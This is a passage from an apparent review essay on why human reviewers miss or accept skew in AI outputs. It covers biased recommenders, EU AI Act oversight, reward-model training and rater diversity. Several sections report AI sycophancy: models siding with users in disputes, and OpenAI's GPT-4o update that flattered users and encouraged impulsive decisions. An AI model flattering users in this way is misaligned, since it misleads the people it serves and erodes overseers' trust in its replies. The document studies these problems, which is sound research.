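A reviewer may notice a difference between two sets of outputs but look for its cause mainly in the set that seems unusual. In 2001, Peter Hegarty and Felicia Pratto asked people to explain reported differences between gay and straight men, and the explanations were mostly about gay men. Participants treated straight men as the standard and gay men as the exception, although a difference between two groups depends equally on both.

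*Black figures on White ground* (2025) extended this to race in five experiments with 854 American adults. In one, people read about a poll in which 84 percent of one group and 44 percent of the other trusted their local police, and explained the difference in their own words. The researchers varied which group trusted the police more. On average, an explanation mentioned 0.78 attributes of Black Americans and 0.23 of White Americans. Across the experiments, explanations focused more on Black Americans even when the White result was the less expected one (0.33 standard deviations), though the difference was larger when the Black result was less expected (0.86).

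In the last experiment, which had a balanced sample, Black and White participants both focused on Black Americans. People can take another group as the norm, as did the women who overlooked the missing neurosurgeons. *Analytic Racecraft* gives another reason not to infer someone's defaults from their demographic group. When 1,211 people rated how racist anti-immigrant tweets were, people within each racial category disagreed much more than they agreed, even where the categories' averages differed.

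If an assistant writes warmer reference letters for women than for men, reviewers who treat men as the default would ask what the assistant believes about women. They might never ask whether its letters for men are unusually cold.

### Doubting everyone's judgement but one's own

People could in principle correct for their own position if they knew it was affecting them, but the bias blind spot suggests that they mostly think it isn't. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to people, including the hostile media effect, and asked how much each applied to them and to the average American. Participants rated themselves as less susceptible.

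The original studies were small, with between 24 and 91 participants. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of them in preregistered experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by one standard deviation. They also rated themselves as having fewer everyday shortcomings, such as procrastination, by about a third of a standard deviation, whereas the original study had found no difference. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot* records the outcome as "mixed", presumably because of the result on shortcomings, since the main result held.

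These are self-ratings, so they don't show how biased anyone actually was. But they make it doubtful that reminding reviewers to be objective will lead them to correct their judgements. In another of the 2002 studies, people who had rated themselves better than average read about the tendency to do this, and a large majority still insisted their ratings were accurate or even too modest. Reviewers who are warned about missing things can look for them in the text, but to act on a warning about bias they have to find something in themselves that they don't think is there.

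### Failing to see a skew and declining to call it one

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates missing a skew from noticing it and accepting it. It needs two numbers: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of skewed answers that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate *F*, which is the share of unskewed answers that the same reviewer flags. A function called *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Then

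sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells skewed answers from unskewed ones. The threshold measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting.

Two reviewers might each flag 30 percent of skewed answers. Anna also flags 30 percent of the unskewed ones, so her sensitivity is 0 and she is guessing. Ben flags only 2 percent of the unskewed answers, so his sensitivity is about 1.5 and his threshold about 1.3. He can see the skew reasonably well but rarely thinks it worth reporting. If he lowered his threshold to 0, he would catch 78 percent of the skewed answers, but he would also flag 22 percent of the others. Asking Anna to be stricter would only make her flag more answers of both kinds.

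The calculation requires knowing which answers are skewed. Levari and colleagues say they couldn't compute either number for their data because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a face is threatening. Experimenters who study AI answers can avoid this problem by adding the skew themselves, for example by writing one version of an answer with an American assumption and another without it.

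The explanations differ in whether they affect sensitivity or the threshold. Inattentional blindness and the difficulty of noticing absences lower sensitivity, while concept change and false consensus mainly raise the threshold. In the reference-point model, sensitivity doesn't change, but a reviewer has two thresholds, a low one for answers that lean away from their own view and a high one for answers that lean towards it. An overall average would hide this difference, so researchers would have to calculate the threshold, *c*, separately for each direction.

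### Predictions for people who review AI answers

| Explanation | Who should be affected | What reviewers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-positive effect | Everyone | Notice one unusual character more often than the lack of any, and improve when the form asks what is missing |
| Inattentional blindness | Everyone, perhaps experts most | Miss more skew while scoring accuracy or style than while reading freely |
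| Rare targets | Everyone who gets feedback | Miss a larger share of planted skews when few answers contain one |
| Concept change | Everyone without feedback | Flag fewer borderline answers after a long run of clearly skewed ones |
| False consensus | People who share the default | Overestimate how many users would have wanted it |
| Hostile media effect | People with strong views | See less slant in an answer the closer it is to their own view |
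| Norm theory (Hegarty and Pratto) | Anyone who takes the same group as normal | Explain a difference by the marked group, even when the treatment of the unmarked group is what changed |
| Bias blind spot | Nearly everyone | Deny that their own view influenced a rating, whether or not it did |

An experimenter needs two groups of reviewers, one that holds the default and one that doesn't, to tell the general explanations from those about shared defaults. The experimenter has to measure directly who holds the default, because demographic labels are a poor substitute. Both groups would judge the same mixture of skewed and unskewed answers. If both miss the skew equally often, the general explanations are enough. If only those who hold the default miss it, sharing the default matters, and how often they wrongly flag unskewed answers will show whether they couldn't see the skew or didn't object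 to it. The experimenter would also need a second set of answers skewed in the opposite direction. Without it, one group might do better simply because it contains more careful readers.

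## Do people miss skew when they review AI systems?

People often let a skew through when they review AI systems, but failing to notice it is only one of the reasons. In one experiment, people looked at skewed training pictures and mostly reported no bias. In another, they had almost no way of detecting the skew and followed the system's advice. In a third, researchers told professionals about the skew beforehand, but the skew still affected their decisions. Each study covers only part of the experiment outlined in the previous section.

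### Pictures sorted by race

An AI system that recognises emotions learns from photographs labelled "happy" or "unhappy". If all the happy faces are white and all the unhappy faces are Black, the system may learn to treat race as a sign of mood. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested whether people without technical training would see the problem. They built 12 versions of a prototype and ran three online experiments with 769 people in total.

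Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five sets of pictures: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three, most said they noticed no bias.

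Someone who reads one story about a male CEO can't see the other 999, but these participants had the pattern in front of them. So showing reviewers many examples together may not be enough if they don't know which feature to compare.

However, the researchers asked participants about the system, not the pictures. A participant could have seen that every happy face was white without knowing that this affects what a system learns. The published conclusion is consistent with this, since it is only that the make-up of the training data "is not an effective cue to communicate algorithmic bias". Sundar makes a stronger claim in the university's account, that people failed to recognise the link between race and emotion. To establish that, researchers would need to ask people what the happy faces had in common.

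Participants were much better at recognising bias in the system's performance. When the system classified white people's emotions correctly and Black people's incorrectly, they called it biased and, according to Chen, then ignored the training pictures. But many defaults, such as always making a CEO a man, never produce a visible error like this.

Black participants saw more bias than white participants, mainly when all the unhappy faces were Black. The set with only white faces is closer to an unmarked default, because it leaves Black people out without showing them in a bad light. Black participants were not clearly more likely than white participants to see bias in that set. People may notice an unflattering picture of their own group more easily than they notice that their group is missing, which would fit the feature-positive effect.

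### Choosing whom to interview

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to biased advice. They asked 528 Americans from an online panel to pick candidates for jobs, and analysed 1,526 of the decisions. Eight of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four had similar qualifications, which the researchers had checked by having 40 other people rate the work histories. The fifth candidate's work history was for a different job, so choosing him showed that a participant wasn't paying attention. Anyone who chose three of the four suitable candidates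 had to favour one racial group.

The résumés signalled race through names and memberships. An Asian candidate might belong to an "Asian Student Union", while a White candidate belonged to a plain "Student Union". The researchers left out the word "White" because it could have suggested White supremacism. They also relied on an unmarked default, since Americans often assume that someone is White when race isn't mentioned.

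Each participant made the first decision without AI and the next three with simulated recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers set the moderate level by having three real language models rank résumés and copying how often the models favoured White candidates. They also created a reversed version. The severely biased recommender always chose both candidates from one group. It matched common American stereotypes when it chose White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status jobs, and contradicted them when it did the opposite.

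The table shows how often the recommender favoured White candidates and how often people did.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias, copied from real models | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
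| Severe bias, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe bias, contradicting stereotypes | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Without biased advice, people chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. With moderately biased advice, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommender's. When the bias was severe, they resisted it slightly but still followed the advice about 85 to 90 percent of the time.

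People followed the recommender's bias almost equally whether it matched the stereotypes or contradicted them. For high-status jobs, they favoured White candidates 90 percent of the time when the recommender did, and non-White candidates 91 percent of the time when it favoured those candidates. This looks like deference to the recommender. If shared defaults were the main cause, people should have accepted bias that matched the stereotypes and resisted bias that contradicted them.

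Wilson and colleagues gave participants an implicit association test, in which the speed at which people sort words and pictures indicates which ideas they connect. On average, participants held the stereotypes, associating White people with high status more than they did Black, Asian or Hispanic people. But neither these scores nor participants' stated beliefs about the groups helped predict whom they chose.

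### Why following the advice could be reasonable

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can notice a biased recommender, because each participant saw only one "severely biased" set of recommendations. A fair recommender that picked two of four equally good candidates at random would produce such a set a third of the time, because in two of the six possible pairs, both candidates belong to the same group. Even an alert participant therefore had little reason to suspect anything.

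The candidates were also nearly equal, so people had no strong reason of their own to prefer anyone and could sensibly use the recommendation as a tiebreaker. The 90 percent figure would probably be lower if the recommender had favoured clearly weaker candidates.

Inattention may have increased the deference too. Participants chose the obviously unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 decisions (15 percent). Wilson and colleagues excluded those decisions, but some of the remaining ones may have been just as hurried. They also excluded 429 decisions because of an error in the recommendations.

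The recommendations influenced even people who said afterwards that they hadn't been important to them. When severe bias contradicted the stereotypes, these people's choices differed by an average of 49 percent from their choices without AI, compared with only 4 percent when it matched the stereotypes. This is the reverse of what we would expect if people were more likely to miss bias that matched their own defaults. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias in favour of White candidates for good jobs was more obvious. Americans have heard a lot about it, so they may be on guard against it, just as they can recognise a familiar political slant. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the bias.

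People may rely less on an AI system's recommendations when they notice that the system is biased. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish job candidates, in which people did so.

### Taking a bias test first

Some participants took the implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. Employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training, so an effect on later decisions would have practical value.

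Taking the test first increased the preference for Black candidates in high-status jobs by 13 percent, and for Hispanic candidates by almost as much. It reduced the preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs by about 13 percent. All these changes went against the stereotypes.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The overall pattern across high- and low-status jobs was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The test also changed how people matched candidates to jobs in general, and the analysis didn't show that it made them less likely to follow the recommender. The test may have worked simply by revealing that the study was about race, which the instructions had concealed.

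### Professionals who knew about the bias

The European Commission's research service ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy who make such decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

They first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. The participants also received a small sum that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan.

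The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" systems used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" systems left out gender and nationality. The generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair system, and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

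The professionals didn't have to discover the bias themselves, because the instructions warned that relying on the generic system might lead to discrimination and said that relying on the fair one would avoid it. They also saw how heavily the system weighted each trait. An example of the decision screen shows two plus signs next to a male applicant's gender and two minus signs next to a female applicant's.

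The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a system clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

That small influence changed the overall pattern. Professionals working alone favoured women when other traits were equal. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

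### Following a system and agreeing with it

Professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Before choosing, they had stated which traits they valued, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Those who stated such preferences were more likely to act on them, and the effect was about the same whether they had a fair system, a generic one or none.

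Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences, but this doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it more. Suppose a system that prefers Germans raises everyone's chance of choosing the German applicant by 5 percentage points. A professional who would have chosen the German 60 percent of the time now does so 65 percent of the time, and one who would have done so 40 percent of the time now does so 45 percent. The first seems to follow the system much more, although it influenced both equally. These numbers are invented, but they fit the finding that preferences had the same influence with and without AI.

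When reviewers share an AI system's defaults, a high rate of agreement can have two causes. Reviewers may approve an output because the system recommended it, or because they would have chosen it anyway. Only a comparison with decisions made without AI can separate the two.

The professionals deferred far less than Wilson's participants, who followed severe bias about nine times in ten. The professionals also had real differences between applicants to weigh, money depending on the result and an explicit warning. Any of these, or their experience, could explain the gap. The two figures also measure different choices, so the difference between them isn't a meaningful estimate of the effect of warnings or expertise.

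Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why someone might knowingly accept a discriminatory recommendation. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. With so few volunteers, the interviews can't show how common these reasons are.

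The payment may have encouraged the same behaviour. If gender or nationality helped predict performance in the experiment, professionals could earn more by using it. Some may have noticed the discrimination and disliked it but accepted it for the money, while others may have thought it justified.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The Commission's findings are directly relevant to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses.

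Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
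- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police, migration and border control.

The professionals in the Commission's experiment had much of what the article requires. They knew what the system used, saw how it graded each applicant and could reject its advice at any time. The discriminatory system still changed whom they chose. A provider could therefore meet many of these requirements without preventing discrimination. But the experiment did not include the training or supervision that a real employer could add, and its warning was about discrimination by the system, not people's tendency to over-rely on it.

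Article 14 names automation bias but not the opposite problem, in which overseers override a fair system to suit their own preferences. The full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends reviewing the decisions in which people override a system. It also recommends checking final outcomes for discrimination, since testing the AI alone would miss bias that overseers add.

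Awareness is also difficult to require. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that the law makes providers responsible for enabling awareness, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. A provider can explain the danger in a manual, but it can't control how quickly a recruiter has to process applications. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that regulators still lack a clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias.

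None of these obligations applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

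### When the assistant agrees with its user

If an assistant tends to agree with its users, its default position changes to match each user's views. If people are slow to object to views they share, this skew should be especially hard for users to catch.

The experiments by Rathje and colleagues, described earlier, support this prediction, since people saw bias in the chatbots that disagreed with them but not in those that agreed. But the conversations were about politics, where people may already expect opponents to be biased.

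*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested flattery in personal disputes. The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected only posts where the forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

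That figure could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. Readers had blamed every writer, so a model could err only by being too lenient, and one that answered at random would side with the writer half the time. Flattery is the more likely explanation because the models also endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did on general requests for advice.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts and read an AI reply that took the writer's side or didn't. In the second, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified or unjustified.

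| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the other | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (7-point scale) | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more. They called it objective about as often as they did the other AI, and some described its replies as an "honest assessment" or "free from bias".

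The one difference from Rathje's result is that people didn't describe the AI that disagreed with them as less objective. This may be because Rathje and colleagues asked people directly about bias. People may also expect to be told they were wrong when they consult someone about a quarrel, but not when they discuss gun control.

In the second experiment, one chatbot had to defend the participant and the other had to find fault. The experiment shows that people could still see a chatbot as objective when its instructions had fixed its verdict before the participant described the conflict. It can't show that the flattering chatbot gave the wrong verdict to any particular person, because nobody outside the conflict knew who had been right.

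Fewer than 10 percent of the flattering chatbot's messages encouraged the participant to consider the other person's point of view, while the other chatbot did this much more often. A participant would have to notice that omission while reading a sympathetic reply. The other person in the quarrel would probably notice it at once, but never sees the conversation.

The effects didn't depend detectably on personality, attitudes to AI or how many AI models participants had heard of, so developers probably couldn't solve the problem by asking only experienced users for feedback. If developers train an assistant on its users' ratings, it will tend to become more flattering because users give flattering replies higher scores. This could happen even if the users came from every political and cultural background, since each would be rewarding agreement with their own opinion.

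### Not noticing, deferring and approving

The training pictures are the best evidence that people don't notice skew, although some participants may have seen the pattern without understanding what it meant. Reviewers like these might do better if told which feature to compare.

Deference explains most of the résumé results. Participants had no clear preference for either racial group until the recommender favored one, and they probably couldn't tell it was biased. The Commission's professionals are a better example of people who know about a skew and still let it influence them. Another warning probably wouldn't help them much, but a rule about when to override the system would meet a need they raised.

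Other reviewers approve of the skewed output because it matches their own judgement. This fits professionals who favoured applicants from their own country, and probably many users of flattering chatbots. It may also fit the readers who rated one-sided political answers as fair when the answers took their side. Approval is the most direct result to expect when reviewers share a system's defaults, but they can notice the skew and still approve of it. A banker who believes that Germans repay loans more reliably than Italians can see exactly how a system treats Italians and agree with it. Making the skew easier to see won't change the banker's decision unless the banker also accepts that nationality shouldn't count.

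## Does it matter who the reviewers are?

It matters who the reviewers are if the answers they compare differ on a default and some reviewers don't share that default. A panel that shares the default will usually reinforce it. But even a very mixed panel can't correct a default that appears in every answer it sees.

### How a shared default gets into a model

The model that developers train on preference data is called a reward model, and it gives any reply a score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the usual method. The probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 depends on their scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

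P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(*r*₁) / [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)]

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies that are equally good, except that only the first contains a certain default. Eighty raters share the default and choose the first reply, and the other 20 choose the second. A reward model trained on these choices will settle on a score for the first reply that is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The difference would be the same if all 100 raters had only a mild preference for the first reply and each chose it four times out of five. The scores therefore don't show that a fifth of the raters always reject the default.

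The next step enlarges the majority's advantage. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which training multiplies the assistant's original probability of giving a reply by exp(β*r*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the assistant originally used the default in 70 percent of its replies, a β of 1 raises that to about 90 percent, and a β of 3 raises it to 99 percent, leaving 1 percent for the version that a fifth of the raters wanted.

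Some developers ask several people to judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With three raters drawn at random from this group, the default wins 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 of the time, so about 90 percent of the reward model's training labels favor the default, instead of 80 percent.

This assumes that the 80 raters prefer the default version. If they didn't notice the difference and chose at random, 40 of them would pick each reply, and the 20 objectors would make the result 60–40 against the default. For the default to win, those 80 raters have to choose it more than 62.5 percent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A slight feeling that the usual version reads better could be enough.

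And if both replies contain the default, like the earlier pair of stories about male CEOs, training has no reason to penalise it.

### How much groups of raters differ

The early evidence comes from people who labelled online posts as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) describes two studies, one in which 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and another in which 173 others rated about 600 posts between them. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and conservative raters tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. In the first study, Black and white raters didn't differ clearly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, so beliefs mattered more than race in those ratings.

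These differences also showed up in software. PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, gave anti-Black posts scores closer to the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared existing datasets and models with the judgements of 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The datasets and models agreed most with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer models on some of the same data and found them slightly less likely to agree with White and college-educated raters. The favoured groups varied across four datasets, and the differences were small. The amount of disagreement among raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than any demographic trait did.

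This weakens the case that today's models consistently agree more with White or educated raters. It doesn't show whether they agree more with Western raters, because Brown and colleagues compared people by gender, race and education but not by country.

People's ratings of assistants differ more by age than by politics or ethnicity. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to pairs of anonymous models about any subject they liked, then choose the better one. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those over 55.

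These differences are in preferences for whole models, so they don't show which defaults older people disliked. Many of the lower-ranked models were also nearly tied, so a small change in preferences could move them several places. Participants called 65 percent of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 percent a tie overall. A developer who asked only about trust, ethics and safety would learn little from most comparisons.

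### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces how differences between raters carry over into models. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies that a model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than distances along the scale.

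The researchers then trained seven models separately on ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

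In all three comparisons, the model trained on ratings from the group that found less fault with the replies showed more of that fault. We would expect this if raters who accept a default fail to train it out. However, GPT-4o mini scored the finished models and determined what counted as toxic or lacking in emotional awareness, so the results don't show that one group's judgement was better.

Who the reviewers were had modest effects. Training on the full set of toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

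### Whose views reward models reproduce

Elle tested seven open reward models by having them score the possible answers to survey questions, then converted the scores into percentages to compare each model with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. How closely the answers matched overall depended most on which model was used. But the models ranked the groups fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, and best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

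That result doesn't fit the simple idea that educated Western raters pass on their own opinions, and it may not reflect raters' opinions at all. A reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would best match the group whose opinions were most evenly divided, no matter who supplied its training data.

Christian and colleagues show more directly that raters aren't the only source. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the researchers compared ten built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In general, the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and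 the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships.

The difference was present in the underlying models before any assistant training. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, it persisted through a surprising amount of training. So a developer could replace all the raters and still keep some of the old defaults.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

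On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Before the release, automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose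 to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. They could compare the new version with that standard, whereas a thumbs-up records only that someone liked a reply. A more diverse set of users might well have made the same mistake, as with the flattering chatbots described earlier.

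The episode doesn't prove that experts are good at detecting such problems. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers had doubts, or how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Users also helped reveal the problem, because their feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the full release.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when user ratings are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some models earlier and comment on them directly, which would let them describe problems that a thumbs-up can't convey.

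### Mixed panels and separate results

OpenAI noted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". One proposed remedy is to recruit a mixed panel and publish ratings for each group instead of one average. If the 20 dissenters in the earlier example were the only reviewers from one country, that country's approval would be 0 percent, which the overall average of 80 percent doesn't show.

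Three public datasets make such comparisons possible, in different ways.

| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 104 after quality checks | Whether 350 conversations with an AI were safe | About 103 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons of replies | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | 233,319 comparisons of replies | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

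DICES is best for studying disagreement because nearly all its raters judged the same conversations. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement score of 0.24 for these raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A single "safe" or "unsafe" label would therefore hide a lot of disagreement. PRISM has more raters and more varied conversations, but only one person judged each prompt, so if two groups chose differently, they might have disagreed or just seen different replies.

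Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a more basic problem with PRISM, which led them to build Community Alignment. They first showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India replies that expressed different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for a grieving person. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts freely in English, almost all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and this range covered only 41 percent of people's preferences.

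Raters typically choose from at most four replies. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets contained one that expressed traditional values, so a rater who wanted such a reply usually couldn't choose one.

The researchers then tested whether ideal raters could overcome this, using an AI judge that always chose the more traditional of two replies. This was in effect a panel whose members all rejected the models' default. Training on the judge's choices among PRISM's original replies barely changed the models, even though 21 different models had written those replies. The same happened with each of the other values they tested.

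Changing the replies worked. The researchers asked one model to write "four responses that represent diverse values", which raised the share of reply sets that included a traditional one from 15 to 60 percent. Models trained on choices among these replies expressed the chosen value better than their original versions about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Community Alignment uses this method, and raters explained their choices in 44 percent of its comparisons.

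This is the strongest evidence that a varied panel isn't enough, but it concerns broad values, which a request for "diverse values" brings out. The same request might still produce four replies that all assume an American user or a male surgeon, so a developer would have to ask for variety in those assumptions too.

A developer must also decide how to handle disagreement within a mixed panel. Ali and colleagues found some disagreement on 85 percent of replies and compared five ways of handling it. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points and averaging the ratings reduced it by 23, compared with 16 for a majority vote and 4 for using only replies on which everyone agreed. Averaging therefore preserved most of what was useful for training in this case, though an average doesn't show which group objected.

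### What a rater's background predicts

Demographic traits predict little about how a particular person will rate something. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, including the DICES ratings. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education hardly improved its predictions for people who weren't in the training data. For people in the training data, these traits helped somewhat, but each rater's ID number helped much more, so the model had mostly learned the habits of individuals.

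*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared how well several kinds of information about raters predict their ratings. Raters' previous ratings predicted new ones best, followed by a short description of their values that an AI model had inferred from those ratings. Demographics generally came last and added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. In the DICES data, sorting people into just two groups by their values kept 60 percent of the useful information about how they would rate.

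Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that raters' demographics do matter. They built a model with separate parts that could specialise in different demographic groups, and it predicted ratings better than competing models on several datasets with a lot of disagreement. It did worse on DICES, where demographics mattered little. The model also learned about individual raters, and in four of the five datasets at least 85 percent of the raters in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so demographics may not explain all of the improvement.

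A trait that predicts individuals' choices poorly can still change a panel's result. Suppose 60 percent of older raters and 40 percent of younger ones prefer a certain reply. Knowing a rater's age lets you guess their choice correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Yet a panel of older raters would train the model to give that reply, while a panel of younger raters would train it not to. This is a good reason to balance panels demographically, but not to treat one young rater as representative of young people.

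### Whom to recruit

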